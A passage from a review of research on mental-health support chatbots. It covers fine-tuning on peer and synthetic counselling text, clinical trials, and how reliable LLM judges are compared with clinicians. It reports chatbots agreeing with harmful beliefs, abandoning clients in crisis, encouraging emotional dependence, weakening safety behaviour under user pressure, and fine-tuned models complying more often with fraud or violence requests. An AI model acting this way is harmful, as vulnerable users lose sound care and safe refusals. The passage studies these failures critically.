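Models that started out better gained less. LLaMA2 improved by nearly four points, but it had no training in answering questions, so much of its gain may come from learning to reply at all. Mistral-Instruct, the strongest model, gained 0.05 from the synthetic text and lost 0.23 after training on the coaching sessions.

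The models trained on coaching sessions all finished between 7.66 and 7.80, regardless of where they started. This would fit if fine-tuning gives a model roughly the quality of its training text, since it would then improve models that start below that level and could worsen those that start above it. The judges tended to give scores around 8, which may exaggerate the pattern, but COPES shows a similar one with a completely different measure.

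The Mistral-Instruct result is also complicated because Xu and colleagues had used that same model to paraphrase the coaching sessions, so the model was learning from text it had generated.

In *PromptSense*, Lee, Zhou and Sun (2026) fine-tuned a somewhat newer model, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek, on 2,612 exchanges from CounselChat. They then used reward-based training, in which another language model scored the answers. As an alternative, they left the model unchanged and wrote a better prompt, which included a separate program's estimate of the user's emotions and told the model to respond as a compassionate psychologist.

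Three LLM judges scored replies to 418 test conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 8.73 and the fine-tuned one 8.68. Reward-based training brought the score to 8.74. The original model scored 8.83 with one version of the new prompt and 8.85 with the other, and combining the prompts with either kind of training did no better.

Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting matters more than fine-tuning in emotional conversations. The direction is believable, but the differences are tiny, with all the averages between 8.36 and 9.28, and no person rated the replies. The new prompt also asked for warmth, empathy and validation, and the judges' form gave higher scores to replies that validated the user's feelings. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from telling the model what would score well, and little from the estimate of the user's emotions.

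Practitioners in CounselBench rated CounselChat's therapists poorly, which makes it less surprising that fine-tuning on the site didn't help. A model that already writes better answers would gain little from imitating those therapists.

### When the yardsticks disagree

In Xu and colleagues' study, the two LLM judges gave conflicting results on whether training on the coaching sessions made Mistral-Instruct less safe and trustworthy. The model's score for safety and trustworthiness fell from 7.84 to 7.05 with GPT-4 as the judge, but rose from 7.86 to 7.90 with Gemini. GPT-4 nearly always preferred the models trained on GPT-3.5's text, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it favours writing by a related model.

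A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students also ranked the answers. They had backgrounds in computer science and medical sciences but were not described as clinicians. They usually ranked the fine-tuned models above the originals, including Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna was an exception, as its average rank worsened slightly from 3.75 (1 is best) to 3.85 after training on one part of the data alone and to 4.00 after training on the other, although the LLM judges' average score had risen by at least 0.6 points.

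Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on Psych8k and tested it on about 1,600 multiple-choice questions from mock licensing exams for counsellors. Its score fell from 0.54 to 0.47 out of 1. The fine-tuned model improved on two of three tasks that tested whether it could recognise the thoughts and beliefs that cognitive behavioural therapy works on. On the third, it found more of the right beliefs but wrongly flagged so many others that its F1 score fell from 0.43 to 0.34.

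Vu and colleagues' own models also did worse than plain Llama on the exam. The team had trained them on simulated sessions between a language model playing a therapist and another playing a client, based on questionnaires from 2,090 real people. The best-known of them scored 0.49 on the exam. But when therapists compared single replies from this model and plain Llama without knowing which had written each, they consistently preferred this model's replies. Both results can be right, because the exam tests what a model knows and the therapists judged how it would answer a client. However, only a few therapists took part, and they saw no full conversations.

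In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) compared four sets of invented counselling sessions as training text for the same Llama model. GPT-4o wrote the 760 sessions in their own set, based on diagrams of how patients' thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. The diagrams came from real therapy with six people. Four licensed clinicians ranked dialogues from each set, and GPT-4o scored the models trained on each set.

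| Training set | Sessions | Clinicians' average rank for counsellor competence (1 is best) | GPT-4o's score for single answers (1–5) | GPT-4o's score for conversations (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 31,577 | 2.39 | 3.90 | 3.58 |
| MAGneT | 442 | 3.98 | 4.12 | 3.26 |
| SQPsychConv | 2,090 | 1.97 | 4.07 | 3.80 |
| Graph2Counsel | 760 | 1.67 | 4.29 | 3.81 |

Vu and colleagues made the SQPsychConv dataset. The clinicians ranked MAGneT's dialogues last almost every time, yet the model trained on them came second when GPT-4o scored single answers. It came last in full conversations, with another model playing the client. The single-answer test evidently didn't reveal weaknesses that clinicians had seen in the training text. The same model also failed 12 times out of 20 on questions designed to provoke speculation about symptoms.

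CACTUS has over forty times as many sessions as Graph2Counsel, but the model trained on it scored lower on both tests, so its size didn't make up for its weaker text. Mandal and colleagues report that fine-tuning on their set improves performance, but their main comparisons are between fine-tuned models and leave out the original Llama. These comparisons help a developer choose among training sets, but they don't show that fine-tuning on any of them works better than using the model without fine-tuning.

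The next table sorts the results by yardstick and shows how each fine-tuned model compared with the same model before training.

| Yardstick | Training text | Compared with the same model before training |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to community advice | COPES | Much closer for two models, no clear change for the third |
| LLM judge | MentalChat16K | Large gains for weak models, almost none for the strongest |
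| LLM judge | CounselChat | Practically unchanged |
| LLM judge | Four sets of invented sessions | No untuned model in the main comparisons |
| Exam questions | Psych8k | Worse |
| Raters without clinical training | LLUMI's Reddit comments and votes | Not tested |
| Researcher and students | MentalChat16K | Usually better, but mixed for Vicuna |
| Therapists | SQPsychConv | Better |

The only fine-tuned model that clinicians clearly preferred to its original was trained on synthetic therapy dialogue. Clinicians in these studies never compared a model trained on real peer posts or counsellors' answers with the same model before that training. The strongest result for peer text therefore comes from COPES, on the measure least directly related to a person's wellbeing. That result is a real gain for someone who values a community's knowledge in its own right, but it is hardly evidence that training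 on peer text improves clinical advice.

### Does this training weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless text can make a model less safe, because the model may become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this with emotional text. They trained four open models on 1,431 examples from either EmpatheticDialogues (conversations about personal feelings) or ESConv (emotional-support conversations). They then made 300 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, violence and cybercrime. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

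| Model | Before | After EmpatheticDialogues | After ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40% | 75% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60% | 88% | 44% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 59% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 90% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues sharply weakened refusals in three of the four models. The fourth, Llama, refused almost nothing before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ESConv had smaller, more mixed effects, and Mistral refused more often afterwards.

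Cheung and Yang also trained the models on 1,000 examples from MentalChat16K after GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to sound warmer. Qwen's failure rate rose from 51% to 74%, and Mistral's barely changed. Llama's fell from 95% to 61% and SmolLM3's from 39% to 25%. They didn't train any model on the unaltered dataset, so the effect of the original text is unknown.

Some of these differences may not be real. The untuned Qwen failed to refuse 40% of the requests in the first experiment and 51% in this one, which suggests that gaps of about ten points mean little.

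The scoring is a bigger problem. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". Training on emotional support could lead a model to open with "I'm sorry you're going through this" before helping with a harmful request, and the program would count that as a refusal. It would also count a harmless change of subject as a failure. Some of the apparent improvements could therefore be changes in wording.

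Cheung and Yang argue that warmth itself isn't the cause. In ordinary supportive conversations, the helper is nearly always both warm and agreeable, so a model learns the two together. They rewrote the training conversations so that users were blunt and sceptical and the replies stayed warm but calm. After training on the rewritten MentalChat16K conversations, all four models refused more often than after the warm-only training, although Qwen still refused less often than before any fine-tuning.

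For a support model, agreeing too readily may be a greater danger than helping with fraud. Cheung and Yang cite earlier work in which training on warm replies made models less accurate and raised their tendency to agree with users by eleven percentage points. The woman who feels fine without her antidepressant might ask a chatbot to confirm that she was right to stop. A refusal test would not flag her question, but it would be dangerous for the chatbot to agree.

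The 300 requests didn't test how a model responds to someone in crisis. A developer could fine-tune a model on forum text, find that it still refuses to explain how to commit fraud, and not know whether it had stopped asking about suicidal thoughts. To check, the developer would need to give the model messages from people at risk before and after training, and compare its answers.

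## What do clinicians find when they test support chatbots?

Most fine-tuning studies score a model's individual replies. These scores don't measure how the model behaves over a whole conversation or whether users feel better afterwards. Clinical researchers have studied both, but nearly always with commercial chatbots or prompted general models rather than models fine-tuned on forum text.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

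Kuta and colleagues compared a specialised chatbot with a general one in a randomised trial published in April 2026. The specialised one, ChatMind, follows solution-focused brief therapy, which helps people define a goal and find a small step towards it. One group had to complete three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks. Another had to talk to ChatGPT three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. A control group only filled in questionnaires.

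Of the 185 adults who enrolled, 147 completed the first questionnaire properly and took part: 44 with ChatMind, 60 with ChatGPT and 43 in the control group. None were in psychiatric treatment. The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with the control group, as Cohen's *d*.

| Outcome after three weeks | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Severity of depression and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 |
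| Anxiety symptoms | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the two effects on depression symptoms were statistically significant. On the 27-point scale, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than the control group, and ChatGPT users by 2.47 points more. Both differences are smaller than the change of about 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues consider the minimum for clinical importance.

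The ChatMind result is also fragile. The researchers had predicted that ChatMind would help, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. After correction for the eight planned comparisons, the *P* value was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A two-sided test with the same correction would not have reached significance. The ChatGPT result came from an unplanned comparison with no correction.

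The difference in depression symptoms between the two chatbots was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.39. A trial this small can't show that they work equally well, because either could have a moderate advantage. But it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot needs a therapeutic method to help mildly troubled people.

In the ChatMind group, 39% of participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. However, the researchers counted a ChatMind session as completed once a user started it, while ChatGPT users reported their own sessions. Between 60% and 65% of each group answered the final questionnaire. A table in the same paper lists dropout rates of 66% for ChatMind, 47% for ChatGPT and 44% for the control group, which don't match these figures. By either count, the trial lost more than a third of its participants. People who liked AI were more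 likely to stay, and some participants had come through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

Pooled trials also suggest a modest benefit for depression, but not for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an effect of −0.40 on depression across ten studies with 1,301 participants (95% confidence interval −0.62 to −0.17). Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was −0.03. Such averages can combine very different technologies. Kuta and colleagues note that most earlier trials tested scripted chatbots, and that a 2025 meta-analysis of trials with young people included only three studies of generative chatbots.

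*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of chatbots that run on language models. Three were randomized trials that reported benefits, including Therabot's and one with 865 participants. Yet 21 of the 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection as a problem, and 15 reported inaccurate answers. A chatbot can improve the average user's mood and still mishandle a rare emergency. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents, but their trial of 147 people, none under treatment for a psychiatric diagnosis, was very unlikely to include such an emergency.

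### Psychologists read whole sessions

Questionnaires also can't show what a chatbot told its users. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues examined sessions directly in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025). They spent 18 months observing a text-based service where trained peers counsel strangers using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Seven of these peers prompted models such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku to use CBT. The peers tested their prompts by playing the client in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong.

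Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions. To create these, the researchers took real conversations that clients had agreed to publish and had a prompted GPT-4 write new replies to the clients' messages. In most of the study's 137 sessions, peers were testing their own prompts, and the psychologists reviewed only about a fifth of the total.

From both sources, the researchers drew up 15 kinds of ethical violation in five themes.

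| Theme | Kinds of violation |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; ignoring the client's circumstances |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating harmful beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias |
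| Lack of safety and crisis management | Mishandling crises; failing to refer; abandoning a distressed client; leaving users without expertise exposed to errors |

In one session, a client seemed to imagine that her father wished she had never been born. The model repeated the belief back to her as a heavy burden and never questioned it. Another client wrote that she felt lonely and depressed, and the model replied that it couldn't provide the help she needed. One psychologist called this abandonment and said the reply should have given a crisis line's number and explained with compassion what the chatbot could not do.

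The list shows what can go wrong but not how often, since the study gives no rates. Some entries are also debatable. The gender bias was a warning that appeared when a peer described a female abuser but not when a peer described a male one, and it may have come from the company's content filter. "Deceptive empathy" is a violation only if one accepts that a machine should never write "I understand", a phrase that earns a point on EPITOME, the empathy scale for peer replies.

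The psychologists also read the 27 original sessions, without knowing which counsellor was human. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024; final version October 2026) compares the two sets. The human counsellors, peers with 25 to 40 hours of training, asked better open questions and fitted the method to the client's values. When one client described panic attacks, the peer learned that the client had recently become a father and felt new cultural pressures. The model had the same client's messages but didn't explore how the panic attacks, fatherhood and cultural pressures were connected.

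The peers also drifted off topic, and one paused a session to feed a neighbour's dog. Another treated self-harm as a common response to stress. The model kept to the agenda and explained CBT well, but it lectured, rushed and chose solutions for the client. Both the peers and the model missed signs of depression. The researchers judged the peers moderately effective and the model less effective.

This comparison puts the model at some disadvantage. The client's messages were fixed, so the client could not interrupt a lecture or correct a misunderstanding, and the researchers left out messages that only the human's questions had prompted. For reasons like these, they did not report the psychologists' numerical ratings. But a larger test supports the psychologists' main point. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* evaluated 18 models on CBT and found them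 much less competent in dialogue than human counsellors, even where they scored high on public question sets.

### Therapists and chatbots with the same client

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, counted behaviours in the responses of 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots to the same two fictional clients. One client was torn between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. The chatbots were the versions available in May 2024 and included GPT-4, Gemini and the companion apps Replika and Pi.

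| Average across both clients | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Scholich and colleagues conclude that chatbots give too much advice and ask too little. The second conclusion is better supported, because the chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words as the therapists. Per 1,000 words, the therapists made about 7.6 suggestions and the chatbots 5.2, but the therapists asked for detail about 17 times and the chatbots only 2.4 times. A client still receives more than twice as many suggestions in total from a chatbot.

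In the emergency, only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Gemini offered a crisis line before the client had mentioned suicide, while Claude and a Character.ai chatbot gave a number two messages after the client did. The therapists noticed that ChatGPT, Pi and Replika told the client firmly what to do about family and worry but became tentative about suicide, with phrases such as "please don't hesitate". Therapists are more tentative about such everyday problems, but in a crisis they ask bluntly whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and they tell the person where to go.

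The therapists did praise the chatbots' reflections of feeling. About half of them approved when a reply named social anxiety as a possible problem, while the others saw this as a diagnosis based on two messages. The therapists knew the replies came from chatbots, which may have made them stricter. The client's messages were also scripted and stayed the same whatever a chatbot said, so a good question could not draw out a better answer.

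### Eighteen newer models and a simulated teenager

Those chatbots are now well out of date. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17 and helped draw up 22 safety criteria. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

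The design lets the researchers change one thing at a time. For example, when a chatbot refused a request, they continued separate copies of the conversation with a teenager who accepted the refusal, one who rephrased the request, and one who applied emotional pressure. They also ran everything twice, with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and asked the model to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence.

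| Failure rate | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%, and with the prompt the models still gave a mental-health diagnosis in 60% of the cases where the question arose. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest overall rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

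The overall failure rates are higher than the rate for a typical conversation because Mock and colleagues count a failure if a chatbot breaks a criterion in any of a scenario's versions, of which there are about nine. In the single conversations they compared, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9% when teenagers accepted outside help and 23.7% when they declined it.

Pressure made the chatbots less safe. Without the prompt, when a teenager pushed back against a limit, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 for advice about medication. The prompt reduced these increases but didn't remove them. The invented woman who stopped her antidepressant could get a careful first answer, then a worse one after insisting that she feels fine.

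Saved reasoning from nine of the models shows that many replies failed even though the model had recognised the risk. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it recognised the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, and 14% when it planned every step. When a model deliberately skipped a step, the reason was nearly always that the teenager had already declined help.

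Clinicians shaped the test, but another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the conversations. On a sample of 30 conversations, it agreed with the clinicians' majority judgement 91% of the time. Most of those judgements concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements where a criterion applied and the reply needed a score, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. No teenagers checked whether the simulated messages were realistic.

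### Which failures resemble forum habits?

Several of these failures resemble those seen on peer forums, and others are very different. None of the studies traced a failure to its source, so the sorting in this table is inference.

| Failure | Similar forum habit | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before questions | Answering a post straight away | Training on one question and one complete answer |
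| Generic reassurance | "It gets better" | Raters who reward comforting replies |
| Agreement with harmful beliefs | Siding with the person who posted | Raters who reward agreement |
| Diagnosis after a few messages | Diagnosis at a distance | Medical reference text |
| No question about suicidal thoughts | The same omission in many threads | Caution about a sensitive subject |
| Long lectures on CBT | None | Textbooks and self-help books |
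| Ending the conversation in a crisis | None | Safety training or a content filter |
| Warnings about minority religions | None | A content filter |

Generic reassurance is probably the chatbot habit most likely to have come from forums. Replika told the suicidal client that "there are many reasons to stick around", which almost any sympathetic commenter could have written. Therapists offered hardly any reassurance.

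The case for quick advice is weaker. Saha and colleagues found that peers on Reddit often asked for clarification before advising, while models did not. The trained peers in *Therapy as an NLP Task* also imposed solutions less often than the model. Developers may lose the peers' questions if they pair each post with a single reply for training. Professionals give quick advice too. One therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study compared the chatbots' instructions to the work of an intern who wants to help.

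Training on forum posts explains chatbots' tendency to agree with users even less well. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the peers occasionally over-validated users and that the model did so significantly more often. Those peers had learned to challenge unhelpful thoughts, so untrained forum users may well agree more than they did. But preference learning and reward-based training could make a model agreeable whatever text it learned from, if the people who rate its answers like agreement.

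Peers stayed with clients in danger when they should have referred them, whereas the prompted model broke off. It repeated an identical, polite refusal, which it is unlikely to have learned from a forum. The failure to ask about suicide plans could have come from forums, where people rarely ask, and instructions seem least able to fix this kind of failure. In SAFE-Teen, a prompt cut emotional dependence by nearly three quarters but left missed signs of suicide risk unchanged. The prompt didn't explain how to recognise such signs, so a more detailed one might do better.

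Iftikhar and colleagues suggest that the model had a poor grasp of clients' cultures because its training text came mostly from the public internet and reflects Western values. They did not test this explanation, but it could plausibly account for why the client from the Global South who felt guilty towards her mother received advice about self-worth.

### How far can LLM judges replace clinicians?

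Clinicians are slow and expensive, which is why even SAFE-Teen relied on a model for its scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) measured what is lost when models replace clinicians as raters. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages on seven qualities, without knowing who had written the replies. The researchers named the resulting 70,000 ratings MentalAlign-70k. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same replies.

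A judge can agree with the experts about which models are better while marking everyone too generously. To separate these, Badawi and colleagues used two versions of the intraclass correlation, one for consistency and one for absolute agreement:

$$\text{ICC}_C = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}_A = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models compared and $k$ is the number of raters. $MS_R$ measures how much the models' average scores differ, $MS_C$ how much the raters' average scores differ, and $MS_E$ the remaining variation. If the experts give three models 2, 3 and 4 points and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is only 0.67 because the judge scores each model one point higher than the experts do.

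The table shows the range across the four judges. Inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts', on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
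| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges could rank models by how much useful guidance the models gave, but they greatly overrated empathy and were least reliable on safety. Claude did better than the other three on safety and relevance, but this doesn't show in Badawi and colleagues' summary, which gives absolute agreement on both as 0.12 to 0.28.

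The correlation for safety may understate how well the judges rate it, because the experts gave all nine models between 4.46 and 4.96, which left few real differences to detect. But all these correlations compare averages over 1,000 replies, and averaging hides errors on individual replies. Claude's average relevance score was within 0.06 points of the experts', but its typical error on a single reply was about one point. A developer filtering a forum dataset has to judge single replies, and in CounselBench the judges missed nearly all the sentences that practitioners had called toxic.

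Badawi and colleagues also repeat the old mistake of mislabeling data. They describe the conversations in their collection as authentic, but GPT-4 wrote the sentences in one source, Psych8k. They describe another source, MentalChat16K, as clinicians talking with young people, but its creators report that the conversations are between health coaches and carers of the dying.

Updating the judge model also changes the scores. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) reran CounselBench, MentalChat16K and the benchmark behind MentalAlign-70k. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Gemini Pro, the newer judges gave identical answers lower scores, especially for empathy and active listening. A support model tested in 2026 could therefore score lower than one tested in 2023 even if it is better.

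Rankings were much steadier. On CounselBench's questions, the three benchmarks' sets of judges all ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, GPT-4.1 second, Llama 3.3 third and the therapists last. Most of the remaining disagreement came from definitions. CounselBench scores how specific an answer is, another benchmark scores how relevant it is, and MentalChat16K scores how well it shows active listening. The therapists' answers scored 0.73 out of 1 for specificity, 0.87 for relevance and 0.54 for active listening, so their apparent quality depends on which criterion the developer picks.

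LLM judges can rank chatbots similarly yet give them very different scores, including on safety. For ChatPsychiatrist, an open counselling model, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average safety score of 4.67 out of 10 and Llama 3.3 gave 8.71. A developer who required at least 7 would release the model based on Llama's score but not Gemini's. Sprigler and colleagues mainly compare LLM judges with one another, so the agreement on rankings could also reflect common scoring tendencies that clinicians don't share.

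LLM judges are therefore good enough to rank a dozen models by how useful their advice is, but not yet to certify that a model is safe. An absolute score means little unless the judge's name and version are reported with it.

### Why results rarely lead back to the demonstrators

A clinician who finds a bad reply usually has no way to learn whose writing the model was imitating. Kuta and colleagues write once that ChatMind was trained to deliver its method, but they describe only prompts and a specialised architecture, and they don't name the underlying model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Replika and the models in SAFE-Teen do not publish their training text. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify even the version.

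The comparisons in these studies don't measure the effect of the training text. GPT-6.1 Sol failed far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two differ in size, pretraining text, human ratings and safety training, and any of these could explain the gap. The researchers deliberately varied only the prompt, the therapeutic method or the user's behaviour. In SAFE-Teen, both the prompt and the user's behaviour affected failure rates, while Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot with a therapeutic method and one without.

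Vu and colleagues' small comparison is a rare exception, because therapists judged the same Llama model with and without fine-tuning on simulated therapy. A similar test of peer advice would need three copies of one base model, one fine-tuned on peers' replies, one on therapists' posts and one on expert-written dialogue. Clinicians who didn't know which copy was which would then have to read whole conversations with each, including some in which the user is at risk and refuses help.

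## What changes when experts write, rank or score the answers?

Therabot's experts wrote whole dialogues, but experts can also define what makes one answer better than another, rate a sample of conversations to check an LLM judge, or write rules that stop a bad reply before the user sees it. A language model then usually does most of the writing, rating or checking on the experts' behalf.

### Ranking answers by seven principles

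Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a set of preference pairs called PsychoCounsel-Preference. Professors of social work and psychiatry helped them write seven principles for a good reply to a client. Four are about empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harmful language. The other three are about whether the reply encourages clients to explore their feelings, supports their control over their own decisions, and suits how ready they are to change.

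Experts neither wrote the answers nor made the pairs. The researchers took 26,483 client messages from existing datasets, including CounselChat, Amod's counselling set and Psych8k. For each message, four models from a pool of 20 answered in the role of a therapist, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle. Two answers became a pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. This produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

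Two therapists hired through Upwork later ranked the answers in a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170. These were fairly easy cases, because the one-point rule had already removed pairs of similar quality.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to a message, and a reward model trained on the pairs picked the best and the worst to form a new pair. The final model's answers beat GPT-4o's 87% of the time, up from 29% before training. But GPT-4o itself judged the answers, applying the same principles it had used to label the training pairs, so a model trained on its labels would be expected to do well. When the researchers told the model to match the length of GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 77%.

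The therapists' own comparisons are better evidence. When length was not limited, they preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time for empathy and every time for encouraging self-exploration, but preferred GPT-4o's 80% of the time for clarity. When the answers were similar in length, they preferred the trained model's on all seven principles.

But the principles leave out some things that matter. In an example that the researchers present as typical of the model's strengths, a client fears that people are trying to poison them and that relatives will kill them. The trained model acknowledges the distress, asks about other symptoms and offers grounding techniques. Neither its reply nor GPT-4o's suggests seeing a doctor. Zhang and colleagues say that a therapist should review the model's replies before clients receive them.

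### Scoring whole sessions

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used expert ratings to train a model on whole conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. They started with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists who practise CBT. It rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, asking for feedback and assigning homework. They added four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble with daily functioning.
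2. Two CBT-trained practitioners, both co-authors, rated 116 conversations between simulated patients and various models. Each conversation had five messages from each side.
3. The researchers gave the scale to several LLM judges and compared their scores with the practitioners'. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with them. The researchers dropped two skills on which the practitioners agreed poorly with each other, leaving nine.
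4. They expanded 106 patient profiles, which describe a person's history, beliefs and habits of thought, to 13,093. A small Google model played the patients.
5. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, held four conversations with each sampled patient. The judge scored each whole conversation, and reward-based training favoured the better ones of the four.

The judge errs on the side of flagging a mishandled crisis. The practitioners marked one in 26 of the conversations with a usable rating. The judge flagged 21 of these and also raised 31 false alarms.

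The reward for a conversation $d$ was

$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{c_i(d)}{6} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j\, v_j(d)$$

where $c_i$ is the score for skill $i$, and $v_j$ is 1 if safety failure $j$ occurred and 0 if it didn't. The researchers set every skill weight $w_i$ to 1 and every safety penalty $\lambda_j$ to 0.1.

By this formula, missing a suicide risk reduces the reward by less than losing a single point on one skill. A model that scores 3 on all nine skills but ignores the risk gets a reward of 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4. If it addresses the risk but scores 2 for homework, its reward is only 4.33.

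Huang and colleagues explain that penalties of 0.2 or 1.0 often made the reward negative early on and destabilised training. At 0.2, that explanation fits if the reward averages the nine skill scores rather than adding them. The untrained model averaged 0.16 on the skills and about 1.5 safety failures per conversation, so its reward would be −0.14 with an average but about 1.1 with a sum. A caption in the paper also calls the reward a weighted average. If it is, the penalty is much stronger than the formula implies, and the careful conversation in the example would win by 0.48 to 0.40.

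The penalty was necessary. Training without it raised the rate of safety failures from 0.38 to 0.43, even though the model's skill scores improved a great deal. The judge put the rate at 0.13 when training included the penalty.

The practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. Average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect score. On the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory, that is a rise from about 0.9 to 3.4. The rate of safety failures, averaged over four kinds of failure, fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Failures to address a crisis fell from 0.5 to 0.2, or about one conversation in five, while failures to address abuse stayed at 0.2.

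The researchers also tried other ways of improving the same model. The LLM judge scored the results on all 11 skills.

| Method | Average skill (0–1) |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human CBT therapists' words | 0.14 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by the judge | 0.31 |
| A better prompt, with no training | 0.47 |
| Reward-based training | 0.61 |

Imitating real therapists made the model worse, much as it had with Therabot's second version. The test may be unfair to this method, since a therapist spreads an agenda and homework over an hour and the test allowed only five replies. More surprisingly, improving the original two-sentence prompt achieved about two-thirds of the gain from reward-based training. In a separate test, GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 0.76 with no special training. Reward-based training may therefore be most useful to a developer who needs a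 small model.

### Rewriting a peer's reply

An older approach improves the peer's own reply. In 2021, Sharma and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-2 to insert or replace sentences in TalkLife replies that showed little empathy. They first removed the most empathic sentences from empathic replies and trained the model to put them back. They then trained it with rewards. The reward for empathy was based mostly on the change in a reply's score on EPITOME's scale of 0 to 6, and other rewards favoured fluent, coherent and specific text.

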